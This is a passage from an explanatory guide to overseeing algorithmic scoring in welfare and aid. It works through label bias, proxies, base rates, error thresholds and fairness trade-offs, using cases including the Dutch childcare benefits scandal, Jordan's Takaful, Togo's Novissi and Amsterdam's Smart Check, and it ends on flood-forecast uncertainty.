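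The error can sustain itself. If the office divides next year's 500 inspections in proportion to the predicted risk, it again sends 400 to Area 1 and 100 to Area 2, and its inspectors again find about 20 and 5 wrong claims. The manager may take this as proof that the model works. If she sends all 500 to Area 1, her inspectors find about 25 wrong claims there and none in Area 2, so the next model will rate Area 2 as free of error. As a result, honest claimants in Area 1 face more letters, visits and suspended payments.

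Dividing the number of wrong claims found by the number checked, as in the last row of the table, removes the false difference between the areas, but only because the inspectors chose claims at random. If the Area 2 inspectors had picked the 100 most suspicious files and found 15 wrong claims, the rate would be 15%, and Area 2 would look three times as bad as Area 1. The most reliable remedy is to inspect a small random sample in every area each year, whatever the scores. This takes inspectors' time and troubles some honest people, but without it the office has no unbiased measure of how many claims are wrong.

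Officials can also misunderstand what a label means, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, who pay this benefit, began using a "risk classification model" to score applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities developed the model by comparing past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The more closely a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The system automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, and the tax authorities immediately stopped payments to the families selected for review.

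An application can be incorrect without being fraudulent. A parent might have forgotten a signature or paid a contribution late. Yet the civil servant reviewing the application could label parents as fraudsters however small the mistake, and the authorities could then reclaim tens of thousands of euros. The authorities also had a financial reason not to distinguish mistakes from fraud, because they had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection. The tax authorities described the model as a check for inaccuracy, so an official who asked what the score predicted would have learned that it did not measure intent.

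The Dutch model may also have had label bias, depending on whose applications officials had checked in earlier years. Amnesty International describes a search that illustrates the risk. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, the authorities investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, at most 2.5% of whom were covered by the alert. When officials check everyone in one group and only some people in others, they find more of that group's mistakes. A model fitted to the results will rate the group as riskier even if its members make no more mistakes than anyone else.

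### Which proxies stand in for what

The inputs to a model can also be proxies, and they fail in two main ways. An input may indirectly introduce a characteristic that should not affect the decision, or it may be a good indicator of what it stands for in most households but a poor one in some.

The Dutch model included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" among several dozen risk factors, and people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty correctly replied that a question about Dutch citizenship divides people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. Parents qualified for the benefit if they lived legally in the country, worked or studied, and used a registered nursery. Citizenship was not a condition, so the risk score could only use it as a proxy for something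 else, and the authorities could have checked people's right of residence directly.

The civil servants who reviewed the high-scoring files would have struggled to notice any of this, because the system did not show why a score was high. People outside the tax authorities exposed the use of nationality. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) describes how RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw reported in May 2019 that the privacy regulator was looking into it, after which MPs demanded answers.

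The regulator found in July 2020 that the tax office's handling of data on dual nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The office should have deleted these data in 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the office still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator later fined the office €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

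The cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the wider scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Amnesty acknowledges that the model was only one of several causes. Harsh recovery rules and officials who ignored warnings caused much of the harm. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risks of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' page on *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

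Deleting the nationality field is not enough, because other inputs can carry the same information. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports gained unusual access to a model that the city of Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. They invented typical profiles, such as a mother in financial difficulty and a migrant man in a crowded neighbourhood, and ran them through the model. The scores rose when the journalists made these people young and gave them poor Dutch. Language is widely regarded as a proxy for ethnicity, so a model can treat ethnic groups differently even if it has no data on ethnicity.

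Takaful's inputs mostly illustrate the other kind of failure. Jordan's National Aid Fund treats high electricity use as a possible sign of higher income. This is probably right for many households, but a poor family may use a lot because its flat is badly insulated or its appliances are old. Human Rights Watch cites a 2020 study of Amman that found almost 75% of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed lived in poorly insulated flats. Nearly everyone Human Rights Watch asked about electricity reported using 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, well above the median of 300.

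Cars are a similar case. A car less than five years old disqualifies a family automatically, and an older one lowers its chances. Mariam, who lives in a poor village in the south, said that her family used its car to carry water and sometimes couldn't afford the diesel. A neighbour had registered six or seven cars in his own name so that their real owners would look poorer. Once people know that a proxy counts against them, some will change what the records show, and the proxy becomes a worse guide to poverty.

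The National Aid Fund replied that the 57 indicators together measure several dimensions of poverty. It said that none excludes a family on its own, apart from a newer car or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, and that about a quarter of beneficiaries own cars. This answers the concern that an old car always rules a family out, but it doesn't show that an old car is given the right weight. The Fund declined to disclose the weights.

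The World Bank called Takaful one of the "most redistributive and cost-effective" poverty programmes in Jordan. The government cited a simulation by the Bank's team, using national household survey data, in which the method approximated households' poverty well. The simulation is relevant evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The algorithm's weights for different governorates (Jordan's provinces) come from the same survey, so the test was not fully independent. A simulation on survey data also cannot detect the false incomes and expenses that people enter in the online form.

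Human Rights Watch's evidence has gaps as well. It conducted 70 interviews, 36 of them with Takaful applicants, but did not draw a random sample, so the interviews show convincingly how the proxies can go wrong but not how often. The applicants who blamed their cars were guessing, since nobody had told them why they were rejected. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so the Fund would have had to turn away over 280,000 even with perfect data.

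### At what level the data combine people and places

Suppose an aid agency funds any area where more than 20% of people are in need. District A has 100,000 people, of whom 60% are in need, and District B has 900,000, of whom 10% are in need.

| | People | In need | Share in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60% |
| District B | 900,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Both together | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 15% |

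If the agency has only the combined figure of 15%, it gives neither district anything and misses a place where most people need help. The result also depends on how the analyst combined the districts. A plain average of 60% and 10% is 35%, which would bring in money for both districts, but it gives them equal weight even though B has nine times as many people.

With separate figures, A qualifies and B still does not, although B has 30,000 more people in need. Separating the figures also exposes a weakness in the rule. Because it uses percentages, it favours small places with concentrated need. Counting people in need would favour large places instead. Someone at the agency has to choose between these measures, and a combined figure hides that choice.

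Mahanta and Johnson report that in the Occupied Palestinian Territories, GANNET consistently merged information from Gaza and the West Bank. Gaza was in an acute emergency, while the West Bank had different problems, so the merged text understated how bad things were in Gaza and misdescribed what people in the West Bank needed. Data Friendly Space reconfigured the system to work by governorate, an area smaller than either territory. Mahanta and Johnson call the error harmful but do not name an aid decision that it changed.

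Household data also combine people. Takaful pays the head of the household, usually the husband or father, so reviewers cannot tell from its records whether his wife has any say over the money. Annual figures can hide as much variation as district figures, as in the Robodebt example, where a claimant had no income for half the year.

The opposite error is to apply a group's average to an individual. Takaful makes applicants more likely to qualify if they live in a governorate with fewer job opportunities. That is reasonable as a rough guide, but if two families are otherwise identical, the one in the governorate with more jobs is less likely to receive a transfer, even if its members cannot find work either.

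Breaking data down into smaller areas can make the figures less reliable. If District A has a tenth of the combined population of Districts A and B, a survey that interviews 1,000 people in proportion to population will include 100 from A. If A is then split into ten subdistricts, each has about ten interviews, so a single different answer moves a subdistrict's figure by about ten percentage points. The right level of detail is usually the smallest one at which the agency makes a decision and still has enough answers to support it.

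### Which faults a non-specialist can find

Someone without technical training could find many of these faults, provided they can see the right document or speak to the right person.

| Fault | How to find it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon data in a Myanmar summary | Open the cited document | Anyone with access to it |
| Propaganda among the sources | Read the sources | Someone who knows the country |
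| Gaza merged with the West Bank | Ask for separate figures | Any attentive reader |
| Foreign relatives left out of household size | Compare the file with the family | A caseworker or the applicant |
| Citizenship used as a risk factor | Read the list of inputs | Anyone who can get the list |
| Unequal inspection behind the labels | Ask how many claims inspectors checked in each area | A non-specialist can suspect it, but an analyst has to measure its effect |
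| Electricity use as a poor guide to income | Talk to applicants, then compare use with household spending | A caseworker for the first step, an analyst for the second |
| Language standing in for ethnicity | Change one input at a time and compare the scores | An analyst with access to the model |

An analyst is needed when the fault lies in a pattern across many records or in how the model uses them. A caseworker who meets three poor families with high electricity bills has good reason to question the electricity indicator. But she can't tell whether these families are rare exceptions or the indicator is wrong for a large share of poor households, and changing its weight because of three cases could make the ranking worse for others. To find out, an analyst would compare electricity use with spending in a survey that records both, separately for well and badly insulated homes.

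Analysts also need adequate documentation to understand a system. Human Rights Watch showed the Jordanian government's technical description of the Takaful algorithm to researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute. The description mentions ten layers of poor households, each with 100 sub-layers, which yield 1,000 "readings". Alex Hanna, the institute's director of research, could not tell from this what kind of algorithm the Fund was using, or whether its developers had set the weights by hand or derived them from data.

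## Checking how often the system is wrong, and for whom

An overseer can count a model's mistakes without knowing how it computes its scores. To do this, someone has to establish the truth for a sample of cases, including some the system did not flag, and compare it with the system's recommendations. The housing figures below assume that the office has done this well and that its labels do not have the biases described earlier.

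### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Suppose the office has 10,000 claims and has overpaid 200 of them. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that have the condition being checked for, is 2%. The model flags 80% of the overpaid claims and 10% of the correct ones, so each claim has one of four outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
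| Correct | 980 (false positives) | 8,820 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

A *false positive* is a correct claim that the system flags, and a *false negative* is an overpaid claim that it misses. Of the 1,140 flagged claims, 160 (14%) are overpaid, so a caseworker will find, on average, nothing wrong in about six of every seven flagged files.

The model still sorts 8,980 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so its vendor can truthfully call it 90% accurate. But because 98% of the claims are correct, a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate without finding any overpayments. When the problem being checked for is rare, accuracy mostly reflects the large number of ordinary cases.

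The model is still useful. A flagged claim is seven times as likely to be overpaid as the average claim, and only about 1 in 220 unflagged claims is overpaid. A flag is therefore a good reason to review the claim but not to suspend payment.

Percentages can mislead even when they separate the two kinds of mistake. The model's *false positive rate* is 10%, because it flags 980 of the 9,800 correct claims. A manager who sees that figure may think that nine out of ten flags are right, when 86% of them are wrong. Both percentages describe the same 980 claims, but the first is a share of all correct claims and the second is a share of all flagged claims, so it is always worth checking which total a percentage is based on.

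The share of flags that are right, which statisticians call the *positive predictive value*, follows from a general formula:

share of flags that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of overpaid claims that the system flags (its *sensitivity* or *recall*), and f is the false positive rate. For the housing office this gives (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114, or 14%.

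If a model catches 80% of overpaid claims and wrongly flags 10% of correctly paid ones, the share of its flags that are right still depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are overpaid. If the vendor tested the model on a batch of suspicious claims, 20% of which were overpaid, two thirds of the flags would be right. In an office that overpays only 0.5% of claims, 4% would be right. A manager who wants to know what share of the flags will be right therefore needs the local base rate as well as the vendor's test results.

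### Counts and percentages

Two common ways to present the housing figures are as percentages and as whole numbers. In percentages, the office has overpaid 2% of claims, and the system flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. In whole numbers, the office has overpaid 200 of 10,000 claims, and the system flags 160 of those and 980 of the other 9,800. Psychologists call counts of this kind *natural frequencies*. They make it easier to work out what share of flagged claims were overpaid because they already include the base rate, so the reader only has to divide 160 by 160 + 980.

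*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis of twenty years of experiments with Bayesian reasoning problems. On average, about 4% of participants solved the problems when the figures were given as probabilities and 24% when they were given as natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Results vary considerably between studies. In the 1995 experiments by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage that made the natural frequency format well known, the shares were 22% and 48%, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023).

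Counts are clearly better than probabilities, but most people given counts still get the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues asked participants to write down their working and found that many who received counts had converted them back into probabilities, which made the problem hard again. They suspect schooling is part of the reason, because German pupils spend years practising with probabilities and may not regard counts as proper mathematics.

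Counts may also be least useful to the people who most need help. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. A more recent trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), compared counts with odds and likelihood ratios, a format some doctors learn. Of 329 medical and psychology students, 36% correctly worked out what a positive test meant from counts and 22% from odds. There was no clear difference among the psychology students alone.

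Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, argue that researchers have focused too much on the format of the figures. They point out that training and diagrams also improve results, including when the figures are probabilities.

All these experiments ask people to calculate an exact answer from the figures they are given. An overseer rarely needs to do that, since an analyst can calculate the answer once and put it next to the flag: "Of every 100 claims flagged last year, about 14 turned out to be overpaid." The experiments did not test giving people the answer, but it seems safer than leaving the calculation to each caseworker, because many people get it wrong even when given counts.

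### Choosing a threshold

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. In the table below, the middle row repeats the example, and the other rows show how the same model might perform with a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Overpaid claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Overpaid claims missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
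| Low | 180 | 2,450 | 7% | 20 | 75% |
| Middle | 160 | 980 | 14% | 40 | 90% |
| High | 100 | 196 | 34% | 100 | 97% |

Accuracy is highest at the high threshold, where the model misses half of the overpayments. An office that chose a threshold by accuracy alone would pick this one, or one so high that the system flags nothing.

Raising the threshold from middle to high spares 784 people a needless review but misses 60 more overpayments, or about 13 reviews avoided for each overpayment missed. Raising it from low to middle spares 1,470 people and misses 20 more overpayments, or about 74 reviews for each. A manager who chooses the middle threshold is therefore acting as if one missed overpayment were worse than 13 needless reviews but not as bad as 74. An analyst can produce the table, but choosing a row is a policy decision about how much trouble for honest claimants the office will accept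 to find one more overpayment.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites similar ratios for tools that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In these estimates, a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. With a range that wide, two reasonable officials could choose very different thresholds for the same tool.

The right ratio depends on what happens after a flag. A phone call asking for a payslip takes ten minutes of a claimant's time, while a suspended payment can mean missed rent. A missed overpayment costs the city money and can also hurt the claimant, who may have to repay a larger debt later. In practice, staffing often determines the threshold. If the office can review only 300 claims, it will use the high threshold whatever anyone thinks about the relative harm.

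In aid, being selected usually helps a person rather than harming them, so wrongly leaving someone out tends to do more harm than wrongly including someone. Aid agencies call it an *inclusion error* when aid goes to someone outside the intended group and an *exclusion error* when someone inside the group gets none.

### Novissi and the choice of comparator

Togo's Novissi programme shows why an error rate means little without comparing it with the alternatives. The government launched Novissi in April 2020 to send cash by mobile phone to people who had lost work in the pandemic. The government had no register of poor households, and the last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. The first payments, about $10 every two weeks, went to people in and around the capital whose voter registration listed an informal occupation.

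For the rural expansion later that year, the government wanted to reach 60,000 people in the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. Researchers surveyed a sample of phone subscribers about their living standards and matched the answers to the subscribers' phone records. They then trained a model to estimate any subscriber's poverty from their phone use.

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, compared this method with several others. The programme could afford to pay 29% of people in the eligible areas, so they calculated what share of the poorest 29% each method would leave out. They also used an earlier household survey to simulate a nationwide programme. Each method selects as many people as there are in the target group, so the number of poor people it wrongly leaves out (exclusion errors)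 equals the number of less poor people it wrongly selects (inclusion errors).

| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
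| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |
| Random selection | 70% | 71% |

A proxy means test estimates what a household consumes from facts that are easier to record, such as what it owns.

In the rural programme, the phone method missed 53% of the people it was meant to find. That looks terrible on its own, but selecting whole cantons would have missed 67%, so the phone method reduced the error by about a fifth. In the national simulation, it reduced the error by only 4% compared with selecting cantons, and raised it by about a third compared with a proxy means test, which would have missed 37%. Supporters and critics of the phone method could therefore each quote an accurate comparison that favours their side.

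The right comparison depends on what the agency could do instead. Togo could not run a proxy means test on its whole population during a pandemic, so the fair comparison was with the geographic methods. An agency with a year to prepare and money for a household survey should compare the phone method with the survey. J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers, notes in *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* that traditional methods may do better when there is more time and data. It also mentions a later study with data from four developing countries, but an agency elsewhere would still need to test the method against its own local alternatives.

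Random selection is a useful baseline because it shows how accurate selection would be with no information. In the rural programme, the phone method classified 69% of people correctly, compared with the 59% a lottery would have classified correctly. The original rule was worse than a lottery at finding the poorest, but it was meant to reach people whom the lockdown had stopped from working.

The rural figures may somewhat overstate how well the phone method works. The researchers could not measure consumption in a phone survey, so they defined "the poorest" by a proxy means test, which captures only about 48% of the variation in consumption. They also trained the phone model to predict that same test, which gave it an advantage over the geographic methods. In the national simulation, which used measured consumption, the phone method's lead was much smaller, and selecting farm workers first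 did slightly better than the phone method.

The share of selected people who were really among the poorest also fell by 10–14% when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old. According to Aiken and colleagues, this loss is nearly as large as the phone-based method's gain over geographic targeting.

Poor people could also drop out at steps other than the model. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, 72% of those who tried succeeded, and the model correctly identified 47% of the poorest. If these steps were independent, only about 14 of every 100 poor people in the eligible areas would have received money. The true figure will differ because the steps overlap, but an overseer who looked only at the 53% of the poorest people the model missed would overlook most of the exclusion.

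Aiken and colleagues found that the phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. This check covered only people with phone records. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, so a programme could pass the check and still reach far fewer women than men.

### Two groups with different base rates

Even when a model has the same error rates for two groups, its flags can be correct more often in one group than in the other. Suppose the 10,000 housing claims above come from people with steady incomes, and the office has another 10,000 from people with irregular earnings. Irregular earnings are harder to report correctly, and the office has overpaid 4% of these claims. The model again catches 80% of the overpaid claims and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones.

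| | Steady incomes | Irregular incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims | 200 | 400 |
| Overpaid claims flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Correct claims flagged | 980 | 960 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 25% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 10% | 10% |

Claimants who have done nothing wrong face the same 10% risk of being flagged in both groups, which seems fair. But people with steady incomes could complain that flags against them are wrong more often than flags against the other group.

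Suppose an analyst then rebuilds the model so that 25% of flags are right in both groups, while it still catches 80% of overpayments. Among people with steady incomes, the 160 correct flags must now be a quarter of all flags. That means 640 flags, of which 480 are false, so 4.9% of people with correct claims are wrongly flagged. Honest claimants with irregular incomes still face a 10% risk of a false flag, and they now have reason to complain because their risk is about twice as high.

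Chouldechova shows that this conflict is unavoidable by rearranging the formula for the share of flags that are right (PPV below):

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, then the false positive rates, the false negative rates or both must differ.

She wrote the paper in response to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both sides could be right about the numbers because the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants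 in the data from Broward County, Florida. They disagreed about which number to use to judge whether the tool was fair.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of flags. They consider three conditions. The first is *calibration* within each group, which means, for example, that in each group about 20% of the people who score 0.20 have the property in question, such as an overpaid claim. The second is that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people who don't have it.

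Suppose overpaid claims score 0.51 on average and correct ones 0.01, in both groups. Among people with steady incomes, the average over all claims is 0.02 × 0.51 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.02, which matches the base rate of 2%. Among people with irregular incomes, it is 0.04 × 0.51 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.03, although the office has overpaid 4% of their claims. Their scores are too low, so the model is not calibrated for them. Raising their scores to correct this would make the two groups' averages differ for overpaid claims, correct claims or both.

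According to the theorem, all three conditions can hold at once only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if one of these is close to true. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so replacing the software with a panel of caseworkers would not avoid the conflict.

When base rates differ, statistics alone cannot settle whether a system is fair. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". An overseer who hears that a system has passed a fairness test should find out which measure the testers used and who chose it. It helps to ask for the four counts for each group, because they can calculate the other measures from those counts.

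The overseer should also ask whether the difference in base rates is real or only reflects unequal inspection, as in the earlier example of the two areas. The choice of measure then depends mainly on what a flag does to people. The risk to people who have done nothing wrong deserves particular attention if a flag leads to an investigation, while the share of needy people missed in each group matters more if it leads to aid.

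### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced these choices when it built Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications that needed investigation. City officials, who knew about earlier Dutch failures including the childcare benefits scandal, began designing it in 2019. They wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated, and avoid bias. A false positive was serious because an investigator could ask applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes.

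Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 facts about each application, but not gender, nationality or age, and sent every application scoring above 0.56 for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own data and gave them only totals, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

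| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating, so a conflict like this is to be expected from the theorems. Biased labels may partly explain that difference in rates. The city admitted that staff had to rely on subjective judgement to decide what was "worth investigating".

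The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the measure understates the gap among applicants who needed no investigation. In that group, non-Dutch people were about 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged, compared with about 30% on the city's measure.

#### Reweighting the data

Further tests in 2022 found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city had also measured the bias of its caseworkers, who more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. These results come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and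 the newspaper Trouw.

The city's data scientists tried to remove the bias by *reweighting*, which means making some past cases count more than others when the model learns. In an invented example, past reviewers judged 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 40 of 100 Western ones worth investigating. Counting each of those 60 non-Western applications as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 gives both sets a total weight of about 50. For the Western applications, the 40 judged worth investigating count as 1.25 each and the other 60 as 0.83 each, so both sets again total about 50. The model is then much less likely to rely on facts that merely indicate nationality.

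This worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents, who already faced a higher risk of a wrong flag, and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

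The theorems show that the gaps between groups cannot all be zero at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Lighthouse Reports goes further than they support when it calls such trade-offs "mathematically guaranteed" and writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A model that predicts better for everyone can narrow several gaps together, so an overseer should not accept the theorems as an excuse for every gap.

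#### The pilot and why the city stopped it

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The aim had been to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more than the caseworkers' process did. It was also barely better at finding applications that needed investigation. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, a reversal of the earlier bias, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

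Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had the label "worth investigating", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The training data, like the vendor's test on suspicious claims, therefore gave a misleading idea of how useful the flags would be. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

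Some of the reversal could be chance. In an invented example, a model wrongly flags 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women, so the rate for women is 22% higher. With groups of that size, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear nearly one time in five even if the true risks were equal. A pilot large enough to measure the total number of flags may therefore be too small to compare groups. The model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the bias of the two.

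Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted to keep testing, perhaps for another 12 months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

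In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, a committee that included people on welfare, had called for an end to the project. Its members argued that using an algorithm to check everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. No adjustment between groups could have answered this objection, because it was about the base rate of fraud. The city had consulted the council and removed some variables, including age, after its criticism, but went ahead with the pilot.

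The official Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check was last changed in September 2025 and marks the system as out of use. It still lists among the system's advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do. The city made these findings before the pilot, so anyone relying on such an entry should check when the tests took place.

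When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, decisions went back to caseworkers, whose screening the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, although the city hardly treated it as one. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. One possible answer is that a model applies the same fault to every application while caseworkers differ from one another, although in the city's figures the caseworkers' mistakes also had a pattern. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

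## Reading uncertainty in forecasts and AI-written summaries

Amsterdam ran its model on nearly 1,600 real applications before deciding whether to keep it. By contrast, an agency that wants to send cash ahead of a flood has a few days and a single forecast for one river. It has to judge how far off the forecast could be and whether acting makes sense anyway.

### Chance, thin data and a model that no longer fits

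Suppose a river has flooded a town in 6 of the past 30 years, and an analyst puts next year's risk at 20%. Even if 20% is exactly right, nobody can tell whether the river will flood next year. This uncertainty comes from chance in the flooding itself, and a longer record would not remove it.

Thirty years is also a short record. A river with a true risk of 15% or 30% could easily have flooded six times, and a standard 95% interval for the risk runs from about 10% to 37%. This uncertainty comes from having few years of data, and measurement errors, such as misread gauges, add to it. It shrinks as good records accumulate.

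The river may also have changed. If silt has raised its bed, the past 30 years are a poor guide to next year, and a longer record would only give a more precise estimate of how the river behaved before the silt built up.

The interval of 10% to 37% reflects only the uncertainty that comes from having little data. An interval for a future event, such as "the river will peak between 20.1 and 20.7 metres", should also account for chance. Neither interval normally accounts for the possibility that the model doesn't fit the new situation, because analysts calculate both assuming the model is right. The reader has to ask separately what has changed since the period the data cover.

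For example, Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, estimated the water level that the Jamuna river in Bangladesh should reach once in ten years at the Bahadurabad gauge. The estimate was 20.5 metres using records from 1964 to 2020, but 20.7 metres using only records from 1991 onwards. Hassan suspects that climate change and silting caused the difference. A planner who uses the longer record will underestimate today's floods, even if the uncertainty interval is narrow.

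A good model's confidence falls in unfamiliar conditions. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, describes a flood-warning model for Bangladesh whose confidence fell when extreme weather departed from past patterns. Utkar writes for Omdena, an AI company, and gives no figures, but also reports that crisis-forecasting tools sometimes showed less risk than people on the ground saw when data were incomplete. This is much like a map that treats townships without reports as undamaged.

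### What a short record can prove

To test whether forecasts of 30% are well calibrated, someone has to collect many of them and check whether the event followed about 30% of the time. A single outcome, whether or not the flood comes, can't show that a 30% forecast was right or wrong.

If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 30% chance, about 6 should happen, but anything from 2 to 10 would be unsurprising. If the events are independent and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the count will fall in that range more than 97% of the time. But if the true chance is 50%, the count will still fall there about 59% of the time, so 20 forecasts will often fail to expose a serious fault. With 200 forecasts, the two cases are easy to tell apart, because usually between 47 and 73 events will happen if the true chance is 30%, and about 100 if it is 50%.

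A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If a town floods one year in five, a forecaster who says "20%" every year is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to move the cattle. A useful forecast also has to be higher before flood years than before other years.

Severe floods are rare, so an agency may wait decades for 20 real tests. Analysts usually back-test instead, running today's model on past years. Overseers can ask whether the analysts chose the threshold using those same years, since that makes the trigger look better than it will be in future.

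### When acting early is worth the cost

Suppose early action costs $1 million, and a flood would do $10 million of damage, of which early action would avert $4 million. Call the cost C, the damage D, the avertable loss L and the probability of a flood p. An agency that waits expects to lose p × D. One that acts pays C and still expects to lose p × (D − L). Acting is better on average when

C + p × (D − L) < p × D, which simplifies to p > C / L

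The threshold is therefore 1/4, or 25%. At a 30% chance of flooding, acting costs $2.8 million on average and waiting costs $3 million. At 20%, acting costs $2.2 million and waiting costs $2 million. The formula does not include total damage because losses that nobody can prevent do not affect the choice.

An agency that follows this rule will often act when no flood follows. Suppose it spends $1 million acting on each of ten sound forecasts that give a 30% chance of flooding. On average, three floods follow, and early action averts a total of $12 million in losses. The agency is $2 million ahead, even though no flood followed seven of its ten activations. A donor who examined only one of those seven would see $1 million spent with no benefit and might punish the agency for a good decision.

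The donor can fairly ask whether the forecast was 30% at the time and whether floods follow 30% of such forecasts. If floods follow only 15%, ten activations avert $6 million on average, and the policy loses money.

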